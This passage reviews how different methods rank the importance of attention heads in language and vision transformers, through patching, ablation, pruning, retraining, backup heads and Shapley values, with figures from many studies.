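Scores for different steps of one task can also be unrelated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) scores heads separately for abstraction, prediction and retrieval, the same three steps that Nam and colleagues studied in abstract patterns. The three scores were largely uncorrelated across heads. The paper infers that the three sets of heads are disjoint, but even with unrelated scores, some heads would rank near the top on more than one by chance. A head that is unimportant for one step may be essential for another, so this disagreement does not mean any of the scores is wrong.

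### Patching, concept and brain scores

Pinier and colleagues gave every head in 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a patching score and a concept score on the pattern-completion task described earlier. The patching score comes from attribution patching, as before. The concept score is high if a head's outputs are similar whenever the abstract pattern is the same, even when the language or answer format changes.

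The brain score compares a head's outputs with recordings of people's brain activity (EEG) during the same kind of task. The eight patterns form 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much the head's average outputs differed and how much the brain responses differed. The brain score is the Spearman correlation between these two sets of differences.

Across all heads, the brain and patching scores were almost unrelated. Their Spearman correlation averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. The correlation between brain and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in all the Llama models and negative in all the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

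Noise could explain part of this, because the brain score depends on only 28 differences from one group average. Pinier and colleagues do not report how well a brain ranking would match one from a different group of people.

They then zeroed the outputs of heads from the highest to the lowest on each score, and compared the accuracy loss with that from removing the same number of random heads. They also ranked heads by how closely their attention matched two profiles common among the most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B. Repetition heads attend to items that recur in the pattern, and novelty heads attend to the item that occurs only once.

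| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition profile | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty profile | 0.3 points at most | – |

Removing brain-like heads did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. This is compatible with a correlation near zero, because a correlation over the whole list depends little on the top heads. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and the 20 with the highest patching scores are all in the top fifth by brain score, while the order of the others is random. The Spearman correlation would be only about 0.05. The random selections also weren't matched to the brain-like heads by layer, so removing the brain-like heads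 may have done more damage just because they come from layers that matter more.

Removing novelty heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing a typical random set of 800 heads lowered it to below 50%. Removing the 800 heads with the highest patching scores lowered it to zero. A recognisable attention pattern therefore doesn't show that the model relies on a head for this task.

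In Llama-3.1-70B, the repetition profile and the concept score agreed moderately across all 5,120 heads but hardly at all on the top ones. Their Spearman correlation was 0.45, but the top 130 heads by repetition and the top 150 by concept score had only nine in common, compared with about four expected by chance. By contrast, attribution patching and activation patching shared nearly all of their top heads in the same model, although their correlation was not much higher.

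### Agreement among heads that one method has already selected

Some studies use one method to choose a few heads and a second method to check them. This requires less computation than scoring every head with both methods, but it cannot find heads that the first method missed.

Pandere and colleagues studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as a statement that a famous footballer plays basketball. They scored all the heads in six models with a gradient score, which estimates how a small change in a head's output moves the model between the answer in the prompt and the answer in its memory. In each model, they then tested the ten heads that most favoured the prompt and the ten that most favoured memory, using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows effects along chosen routes through the network.

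The six Spearman correlations between the two methods on these 20 heads ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Pandere and colleagues treat them only as supporting evidence, because none was significant on its own (p-values from 0.10 to 0.42). These p-values are surprisingly high, since a correlation of 0.62 across 20 heads would normally have a p-value of about 0.004. The test may have used fewer heads or a different method.

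The correlations may also reflect agreement about which way each head pushes more than about how much it matters. If the scores kept their signs, and both methods agreed on which ten heads favour the prompt and which ten favour memory, the correlation would be about 0.75 even if the order within each group was random.

According to the abstract, five independent methods reach the same conclusion. But in an appendix, Pandere and colleagues warn that they took the heads for path patching and ablation from the gradient ranking, so the overlap with that ranking is not independent evidence. As a separate check, they use an index that directly measures whether a head's output favours the prompt or memory. The sign of this index matched the sign of the gradient score for 55 of 60 heads, compared with about 30 expected by chance. Some of the 60 are the same head in a model before and after instruction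 tuning, so they are not all independent. Agreement on sign also doesn't show that the index would have picked the same top heads.

Ablation shows that the selected heads matter. Removing the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered the untuned models' rate of following it by 31 to 83 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the upper half of the same models changed that rate by at most 3 points on average. But another method could have found different heads with an equally large effect.

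*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares a wider range of methods on GPT-2 small, but it also uses a list of heads chosen in advance, taken from a published circuit for the Mary and John task. Most methods largely agreed on how to rank these heads, except for head 6 in layer 9. Learned masks, which are similar to gates, gave it a high score, while integrated gradients and causal interventions ranked it among the lowest. Backup heads could explain this difference. The methods also agreed on a low score for head 2 in layer 11, even though the published circuit includes it as a backup.

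### Selections compared only by their results

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to find heads that locate the evidence for an answer in documents with text and images. The main model has 1,536 heads. The attention method scores a head by how much more attention it gives to the evidence than to the rest of the document. The replacement method swaps the evidence for content from another document and scores the head by how much its attention to that position falls. Both methods give less weight to heads with spread-out attention.

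The researchers call the replacement method causal mediation analysis. Unlike activation patching, it changes the input instead of a head's output and measures the change in attention instead of the answer. A head could therefore score high even if the model's answer did not depend on it.

The top eight heads by each method were used to find the evidence for 608 answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cited evidence that is correct with the share of correct evidence that is cited.

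| Location of the evidence | Attention | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.595 | 0.596 |
| Image | 0.712 | 0.776 |
| Text and image | 0.521 | 0.582 |

The replacement method did better with images, but the two methods did equally well on text. Equal scores could come from the same heads or from different heads that work equally well, and the paper reports neither overlap nor correlation between the two methods.

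It does report these figures for text heads against image heads under each method. The top-four lists for text and image shared one head under the replacement method and two under the attention method. The Spearman correlations were −0.11 and −0.66, respectively. These cover only heads in at least one of the two top-four lists, and selecting heads this way lowers the correlation, as it did for the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that text and image rankings conflict.

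Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compare three criteria for selecting heads in a smaller model, a 144-head classifier that detects prompt injections (text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions). The projection criterion measures how far a head's output pushes the decision towards "injection" or "benign". The contribution criterion measures how much the head contributes to its layer's output, regardless of direction. The influence score is the product of these two measures and the layer's share of the total contribution.

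For each criterion, the researchers removed the top six heads for correctly detected attacks and, separately, the top six for correctly accepted harmless prompts. With no heads removed, the model's F1 score was about 0.912.

| Criterion | Drop in F1, heads for detected attacks | Drop in F1, heads for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Projection only | 0.009 | 0.015 |
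| Contribution only | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score finds the most critical heads. This was true for detected attacks, but for harmless prompts, ablating the heads chosen by the projection alone did more damage. All the drops were small, and the ablation table does not show the effect of ablating six random heads, so it is unclear how much better any criterion is than chance.

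The results differed, so the criteria must have selected at least some different heads. Bouger and colleagues do not report how many heads the lists shared or how the three rankings correlate over all 144 heads.

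## Do different rankings lead to different pruned models?

Different rankings often lead to pruned models that perform very differently if the models aren't retrained. Retraining can remove most of the difference, and even random pruning then works well. But pruned models that perform similarly may have kept different heads, and few studies report both performance and how much the kept heads overlap.

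### Same heads or same performance

When heads are redundant, different selections can perform equally well. The four-head model scores 14 whether it keeps A and C or B and C, though these pairs share only C. It scores 2 when it keeps C and D, a pair that also shares only C with each of the others. Overlap alone therefore doesn't determine how close two selections' scores are.

Larger models may have many equally good selections of heads. Suppose a model has ten pairs of duplicate heads and needs one from each pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally good ways to choose the ten heads. Two methods that choose at random within each pair will share five of the ten heads on average, and they could share none.

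### Overlap and accuracy in the same language models

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report both overlap and performance. They remove the heads that give the most attention to the special token at the start of every text, on the theory that these heads do little else. They compare this start-token score with Mag-SP, which uses the size of a head's weights, and Wanda-SP, which also uses the size of the inputs to those weights. They do not retrain the models.

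The table gives the Jaccard index between the heads removed by the start-token score and those removed by each of the other methods. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over eight multiple-choice tests.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share pruned | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Jaccard index with Wanda-SP | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Jaccard index with Mag-SP | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
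| Jaccard index for unrelated lists | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy, intact model | 64.8 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| Accuracy, start-token score | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy, Wanda-SP | 59.4 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Accuracy, Mag-SP | 54.3 | 40.3 | 50.2 |

If the lists are equally long, a Jaccard index of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their heads. In Llama, the lists from the start-token score and Mag-SP overlap slightly less than unrelated lists would, and the resulting models differ by 23 points. In Qwen, the model pruned with Wanda-SP comes within 2.5 points of the one pruned with the start-token score, even though about 40% of the removed heads differ.

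Pruned models with similar average scores can also differ on individual tasks. On grade-school maths problems, Gemma's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 26.3% with the start-token score and to 2.4% with Wanda-SP. On trivia questions, Qwen did better with Wanda-SP (40.8%) than with the start-token score (37.6%).

The main comparison has no random baseline, and random pruning can be hard to beat when only a few heads are removed. Bouchaffra found that, at pruning rates of up to 12%, pruning GPT-2 heads at random sometimes gave lower perplexity than pruning them by the entropy-based Shapley score.

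The better method can also depend on the task. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used single-head ablation to decide which heads' weights to protect in Llama-3-8B, and compared this with Wanda, which scores individual weights and is the basis for Wanda-SP. With 20% of the weights removed and no retraining, the model pruned using ablation scores did better than the Wanda model on science questions (70.8% against 43.9%) but worse on maths problems (65.4% against 72.1%). Both methods removed individual weights, so this experiment doesn't compare lists of heads.

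### Random pruning with retraining

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, asked whether pruning needs a ranking at all. They removed randomly chosen heads from BERT-base and a translation model, each with 144 heads. They then trained the pruned BERT models for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and the pruned translation models for 30. They averaged each result over three random selections of heads, whose scores typically differed by about 0.2 BLEU or 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

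Pruning 75% of the translation model's heads lowered its BLEU score by 0.87 from English to Russian and 0.46 from English to German. Leaving only one head in each layer for each kind of attention lowered BLEU by 1.62 and 1.03, respectively. BERT's average accuracy over four tasks fell by 0.9 points with half its heads pruned and by 7.0 points with 90% pruned.

Some of the pruned translation models did better than the intact one. With 25% of the heads removed, for example, the Russian score rose from 29.09 to 29.59. The additional training may explain this, as Budhraja and colleagues don't say whether the intact model got the same amount.

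They also tested whether it matters which layers lose heads. Following Voita and colleagues, they treated the lower layers as more important for attention within the source sentence or the translation, and the higher layers as more important for attention from the translation to the source. One version kept most of its heads in the more important layers, and the other kept most of them in the other layers. At 50% pruning, for example, the first version kept six of the eight heads in each important layer and two of eight in each of the others, and the second did the reverse.

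| Heads removed | BLEU, most heads kept in important layers | BLEU, most heads kept in other layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither version was consistently better. But the heads within each layer were chosen at random, so this experiment tests a ranking of layers, not of individual heads. A ranking that identified the essential heads in each layer might still have beaten both versions.

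Which kind of attention was pruned most heavily mattered little until most heads were gone. With 82% of heads removed, the model scored 26.95 when attention from the translation to the source was pruned most heavily, and 27.83 when attention within the translation was. Budhraja and colleagues write that each kind was the best one to prune most heavily at least once, but in their results attention within the source sentence never was.

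In BERT, they also removed all the heads in some layers and kept the feed-forward blocks. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks, in percent, for different ways of removing half the heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9 |
| Random half | 89.0 |
| Odd-numbered layers | 88.7 |
| Top three and bottom three layers | 88.3 |
| Even-numbered layers | 87.3 |
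| Top six layers | 87.2 |
| Bottom six layers | 87.0 |
| Middle six layers | 86.4 |

In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing the middle layers did more damage than removing the same number of layers split between the top and bottom. But the middle six layers are consecutive, and removing any six consecutive layers did more damage than removing the top three and bottom three. Removing the middle six was only 0.6 to 0.9 points worse than removing the top six or bottom six, so much of the damage may come from removing a long block of layers.

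In BERT, the top and bottom layers were about equally dispensable. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) reports that heads in higher layers are typically less important, because the representations of different tokens become so similar there that attention does little more than average them. That may be true of a trained model even if retraining hides the difference in BERT.

The remaining heads could adapt during training, as with jointly trained gates, so none of these results show that the original heads were equally important. Budhraja and colleagues don't report performance before this training. The earlier results for gradient scores, Shapley values and gates suggest that the choice of heads matters much more without retraining.

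Budhraja and colleagues also measured how much the remaining heads' weights changed during BERT's training. The average change differed by less than 10% between any two layers, and they conclude that the remaining heads compensate roughly equally for the missing ones. But BERT was learning the task at the same time, so much of the change may be unrelated to the missing heads. The size of a change also doesn't show how much performance it restored.

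### Good, random and bad selections

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) measured performance before and after retraining. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine tasks with five random seeds each. They then removed the heads and feed-forward blocks with the lowest gradient scores, step by step, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

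The parts that survive pruning form the "good" subnetwork. The two comparison subnetworks are the same size. One is random, and the other, called "bad", consists of the parts that pruning removed plus enough randomly chosen surviving parts to reach that size. Retraining a subnetwork means resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning it again.

The table gives scores before and after retraining on six of the tasks, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

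| Task | Intact | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 76 → 80 | 64 → 79 | 60 → 80 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83 → 89 | 69 → 84 | 63 → 77 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 84 → 87 | 69 → 89 | 62 → 86 |
| STS-B | 89 | 80 → 75 | 53 → 79 | 32 → 61 |
| CoLA | 56 | 51 → 50 | 43 → 42 | 34 → 41 |
| RTE | 63 | 57 → 58 | 51 → 56 | 49 → 59 |

Across these six tasks, the good subnetworks outscored the random ones by about 14 points before retraining and 2 points after. Their lead over the bad ones fell from 22 points to 6. Someone who looked only at the retrained models could easily conclude that the ranking hardly mattered.

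The gap before retraining comes partly from the experiment's design, because Prasanna and colleagues chose the good subnetworks on the same data they used to evaluate them. On the other hand, the bad subnetworks included some of the good ones' parts. If 60% of the parts survive pruning, a bad subnetwork of the same size must take a third of its parts from the good one. The subnetworks also differ in their feed-forward blocks, so heads alone may not explain the gaps.

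When fewer parts are left, which ones are kept can matter even after retraining. Prasanna and colleagues also tested "super-survivors", the parts that survived under all five seeds. For most tasks, these contained about 10% to 26% of the model's weights. After retraining, the super-survivors scored 80 on STS-B, while random and bad selections of the same size scored 12 and 13. But on MNLI, all three scored between 75 and 77.

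### Different seeds keep different heads

The surviving heads often differed across the five seeds. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement between seeds with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks. If half the heads survived under each seed, two seeds would match on a given head 50% of the time by chance, and these kappa values would mean they matched 58% to 66% of the time.

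The seeds changed only the starting weights of the final layer that BERT uses for each task, but fine-tuning then produced different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between them. Another cause, according to Prasanna and colleagues, is that most heads had low scores at every step and the method could have removed any of them with about equal success.

In *Picking the Underused Heads*, Liu and Chen (2023) trained BART-large to summarise conversations. Their heatmaps show that the heads' gradient scores also changed with the random seed and learning rate, although some heads consistently scored high or low. Liu and Chen don't report a correlation, so the size of the change is unclear.

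Liu and Chen averaged the scores over training runs and removed either the highest-ranking or the lowest-ranking heads in each layer. In a trained model, removing the highest-ranking heads lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, by 3.4%, while removing the lowest-ranking heads lowered it by 0.5%. When they removed the heads during fine-tuning instead, removing the highest-ranking heads lowered the score by 1.2%, and removing the lowest-ranking heads raised it by 0.1%. The ranking still made a difference during fine-tuning, but less than half as much as in the trained model.

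Image models can also end up with different heads. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) reduced two vision transformers to six heads each and trained them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Across three random seeds, ViT-S, the smaller of the two, kept no head in all three runs, while ViT-B kept two of its six. Two is still far more than expected by chance, since three random sets of six from ViT-B's 144 heads would almost never share even one.

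### How pruning changes the ranking

A ranking becomes less accurate as pruning goes on. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) pruned heads and feed-forward channels from two Llama 3 models and recomputed a gradient-based score for the parts that remained. Within layers, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% of the parts were removed, and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50% were removed. The parts near the top and bottom of the ranking moved least.

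The lower correlation at 50% may partly be a selection effect, because the surviving parts all already had fairly high scores. The figures also combine heads with feed-forward channels, which are far more numerous, so the correlation for heads alone could differ.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A pruned model is best compared with one that has lost the same number of random heads from each layer. Comparing it only with the intact model doesn't show that the heads were well chosen, because removing others might have done the same damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used the random-head comparison in a small model with 128 heads that had learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. It selected the four heads in the first layer whose outputs varied the most with the code word.

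| Heads removed from the first layer | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| Four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the four selected heads clearly hurt recall more than removing the other four, but the two removals did almost the same damage on ordinary text. Whether two selections are equally good can therefore depend entirely on the test. The selected heads also partly compensated for one another. Removing each one alone lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points, and these drops add up to 37 points, whereas removing all four together lowered it by 69.

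A method can pass a matched-control test and still miss heads that matter just as much. In a copy of the model trained from a different seed, Xu's method selected four heads in the last two layers. Removing them lowered recall from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. But removing the four first-layer heads from the original model's list, none of which the method selected in this copy, lowered recall about as much, to 25.1%.

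In a larger model with 144 heads, removing six selected heads lowered accuracy on a copying task from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six matched random heads lowered it to 10.6%, so more than a third of the drop could have come from removing any six heads in those layers.

One random draw isn't enough, however. In Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, one matched random removal raised accuracy on the copying task from 4% to 36%. Eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, averaging 8%. Depending on the draw, the same selected heads could look much more important than random ones or hardly different from them.

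The number of draws also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the usual estimate is

p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

With one draw, p can't be lower than 0.5. It takes at least 19 draws to reach 0.05.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, scored heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, by their attention to the relevant part of an image and selected the top 100. When they measured that attention from different words in the prompt or answer, the two lists shared only 49 heads in the median comparison. Lists made from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99, so noise explains very little of the difference.

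The lists also had different effects, but only one of two tests showed this. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped the selected heads from attending to the image, blocking heads chosen by attention from the question did more damage than blocking heads chosen by attention from the last word of the prompt. The damage from the two most damaging lists was 17 to 19 standard deviations above that of their random controls. But when they forced the heads to attend to a particular part of the image, no list changed the answers significantly more than its random controls did.

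The data for evaluation should also be separate from the data for ranking. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes such a test on GPT-2 small. The five heads with the largest ablation effects on one half of the examples had an average effect of 0.412 on the other half, measured as a drop in log-probability, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. These averages are for removing heads one at a time, not all five together.

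The same study found a programming error that can make two rankings disagree completely. Some code sets part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer has mixed the heads, so it removes a bit of every head instead of one whole head. The scores from this code had a correlation of only 0.06 with correct ablation scores, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

Whether to retrain depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out which heads the original model relied on, researchers should evaluate the pruned models before retraining and repeat the ranking with several seeds. To find the best small model, they should retrain all the candidates, including randomly pruned ones, for the same number of steps.

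## Is any one ranking the correct one?

No ranking is correct for every purpose. Researchers have used four standards to judge importance scores: the effect of removing a head, the axioms behind Shapley values, whether a head survives when the other heads can adapt, and whether it belongs to a circuit that people worked out by hand. These standards define importance differently, so a ranking can do well by one and badly by another.

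### Removing one head at a time

Kadem and Zheng argue that removing a head gives the strongest available evidence that it matters. A head can have a striking attention pattern that only accompanies the right answer. Removing the head changes the model, so any drop in performance is an effect of the removal.

This is a good argument for intervening, but it doesn't favor single-head ablation over other interventions. Activation patching also changes the model, and Shapley values come from removing heads in many combinations. In the four-head model, removing A and B together is as much a causal experiment as removing either alone, and it leads to the opposite conclusion about whether they matter.

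Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that removing a head can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that other heads can compensate for the missing one. Choosing a better replacement output reduces the first problem but not the second.

### Backup heads

The best-known case of compensation is in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how the model completes the Mary and John sentences, a task called indirect object identification. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists some of the heads by role. Three name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Four S-inhibition heads in earlier layers reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Two negative name movers make the names they attend to less likely in the output.

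The usual performance measure is a margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin by only 5%. Several heads that had added a little to the margin became its main contributors, most of which the researchers called backup name movers. The negative name movers also reduced the margin less, and one started to increase it.

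Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Single-head ablation can therefore give low scores to both name movers and their backups. If a name mover adds 1.0 to the margin and backups restore 0.9 when it is removed, its ablation score is 0.1, lower than that of a head that adds only 0.2 but has no backup. The backups also score low, because they do little while the name movers are present.

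Gong and colleagues tested whether common scores can find the eight backup heads among the 141 heads other than the name movers. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a random backup head above a random non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | State of the name movers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | present | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | present | 0.650 |
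| Attribution patching, corrected for cancelling effects | present | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | present, then removed | 0.941 |

The last score is their own method:

growth for head h = size of h's effect with the name movers removed − size of h's effect with them present

The test is somewhat unfair to the first three scores, because it counts the other 15 heads in the circuit as wrong answers even if they matter more than the backups in the intact model. But a score that ranked those 15 first and the backups next would still reach 0.89, so this unfairness explains only part of the poor results.

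The backups also seem to be specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, causing similar damage. The growth score then found the backups with a probability of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

They also prove that a score based only on a head's own behaviour in the intact model can miss a backup completely. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. More data would not distinguish them, because the two heads differ only after another head is removed.

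Compensation can also change as pruning continues. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup response grew, and copy suppression, which lowers the scores of tokens the model is already about to predict, weakened. Weaker suppression helped offset the removals, but by the tenth removal the suppression had almost disappeared, so weakening it further could do little to offset more.

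### Do backup heads switch on?

Backup heads may not be dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they push against the other head's signal all along, and that removing the signal releases this opposition. They vary the strength λ of the signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed) and fit a straight line:

contribution of the responding component = own + γλ

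A component with a negative γ offsets the signal. Suppose a head has an own term of 1.2 and a γ of −1. It contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 1.2 once the signal is removed. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it looks like a dormant backup that has switched on.

The intervention could reach ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. Seven of them fitted such a line, and all seven were counterweights. Most of the evidence comes from smaller components, mainly single neurons, in four larger models that judged statements true or false. In those models, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This supports a gradual response over a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might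 fit equally well.

The two accounts differ on whether single-head ablation understates a name mover's importance. If its backups are dormant, a name mover with an ablation score of 0.1 may supply 1.0 of the intact model's margin. If they are counterweights, the name mover adds 1.0 directly but also causes them to subtract 0.9, so the ablation score correctly gives its net effect as 0.1. On either account, single-head scores don't show how much damage removing the whole group would do.

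### The Shapley axioms

Held and Yang cite a result that Shapley values are the only attribution method with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the total being explained.
- Missingness: a head that is absent gets no credit.
- Consistency: if a change to the model makes a head contribute at least as much in every combination of other heads, its score does not fall.

This standard handles backups better than single-head ablation does, because it gives them credit for the combinations in which they matter.

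However, a name mover and a backup that can fully replace it get the same Shapley value, as the duplicates did in the four-head model. That fairly reflects what each head could contribute, but the backup contributes nothing in the intact model. Someone who wants to explain the model's actual answers would rank the name mover first.

The axioms give a unique answer only after a researcher has chosen the performance measure, the examples and what replaces a removed head. Two researchers can follow the axioms exactly and get different rankings if one measures accuracy and the other measures loss.

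### Heads that suffice after the others adapt

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish a head's importance when the other heads stay fixed from its importance when they can adapt. They use this distinction to explain two earlier results that seem to conflict. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT and found that the most important head in each layer usually had no interpretable attention pattern. Voita and colleagues trained gates and weights together and found that most surviving heads had recognisable functions. Both results could be right, because the first study kept the other heads fixed and the second let them adapt.

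Wen and colleagues see advantages in both definitions. Training doesn't prepare a model to work without one of its heads, and several heads may carry out a function jointly, so it is reasonable to let the remaining heads adjust before judging how much the removed head matters. But if the remaining heads change too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the heads in the original model, and their importance may not carry over to the original.

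Wen and colleagues' explanation of the conflict is a conjecture. They did not score the same heads under both definitions, and the two earlier studies also used different models and tasks.

Their own experiments used bounded Dyck grammars, artificial languages of correctly nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth. For example, "[()]" is allowed but "([)]" is not. Small transformers with one head per layer learned to predict the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns varied widely. On one string, the average squared difference between the patterns of models with different random starts was 2.2 to 2.3, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

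Some models reached over 99% accuracy even with attention fixed to be uniform. Predicting the right bracket requires information from earlier brackets, so these heads must matter even though their attention is as diffuse as possible. A head therefore does not need focused attention to be important.

A pruned network that works doesn't prove that the original used the remaining parts in the same way. According to a theorem in the same paper, a large enough transformer with random weights can very probably be turned into a close approximation of any given smaller transformer by removing some of its weights, even though the random network performed no useful task beforehand. The theorem concerns single weights, however, and there are far fewer ways to remove whole heads.

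Adaptation also often fails to single out one set of heads, because many subnetworks can perform equally well after training (Held and Yang).

### A circuit worked out by hand

A known circuit seems to offer a standard for checking rankings, because researchers have studied what its heads do as well as how much they matter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by several methods and compared the rankings with the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit.

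They measured the match by average precision. For each circuit head in a ranking, they calculated the share of heads ranked up to and including it that belong to the circuit, then averaged the 26 shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 26/144, or 0.18.

Three of the methods were versions of edge attribution patching, which applies the attribution-patching formula to the connections between components. A head's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its connections. The integrated version averages the gradient over steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. Another version does the same but measures the change in all the next-token probabilities.

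The researchers' own method, spectral circuit analysis, needs no corrupted prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights for 100 prompts, averaging over five paraphrases of each. It then finds the few directions in each layer that account for most of the variation in these gradients. A head scores high if it has a large share in those directions and the layer's gradients are consistent across prompts.

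| Ranking | Average precision | Circuit heads in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, three versions | 0.86–0.89 | 10 (integrated version) |
| Spectral circuit analysis | 0.694 | 10 |
| Random order | 0.18 | 1.8 |

Spectral analysis also did better than two simpler gradient scores.

Each method's top ten heads all belong to the circuit, but the two lists may differ. Spectral analysis ranked the name movers at 2.3 on average and the S-inhibition heads at 5.8, while integrated edge attribution patching ranked them at 6.3 and 6.8. These positions imply that the two lists share at least four heads, compared with 0.7 expected by chance. The difference in average precision comes mostly from lower in the rankings, where edge attribution patching finds circuit heads that detect repeated words and patterns.

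The main weakness of this benchmark is that the circuit came from path patching. Edge attribution patching approximates a similar intervention, so it may score well partly because of that similarity. Zhang and colleagues also tested each ranking by replacing the outputs of its top heads with outputs from corrupted prompts. On the indirect-object task, performance fell about as quickly under the spectral ranking as under edge attribution patching, even though edge attribution patching matched the circuit better.

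Another difficulty is that the 26 heads include the eight backups. If importance means importance in the intact model, a score should arguably rank the other 18 first. But a score that did this and placed the backups randomly among the remaining heads would have an average precision of only about 0.8. *Interpretability in the Wild* also reports that the choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, so some of the 26 are partly arbitrary choices.

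The evidence for the centre of the circuit is stronger, because methods that don't use patching also find it. These include spectral analysis and the method in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which uses only the weights. That paper's method identified all three name movers as heads that copy names and both negative name movers as heads that suppress them. This confirms what these heads can do, but not how much the model relies on them.

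### What a rank correlation can show

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) argues against using agreement between methods as a sign of quality when there is no reliable answer key. The paper studies methods that rank input tokens, not attention heads, but its argument doesn't depend on what the methods rank.

One study compared five such methods on five datasets. The average Kendall's tau between methods, excluding closely related pairs, was 0.27. It was 0.11 for a transformer and 0.43 for a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. If agreement measured quality, at most one of the methods could be close to the ideal.

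Neely and colleagues reject that conclusion because several rankings may be equally good. If two words contradict each other, for example, it is unclear which one matters more, and the same is true of duplicate heads. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, so it can measure the quality of one only if the other is known to be correct.

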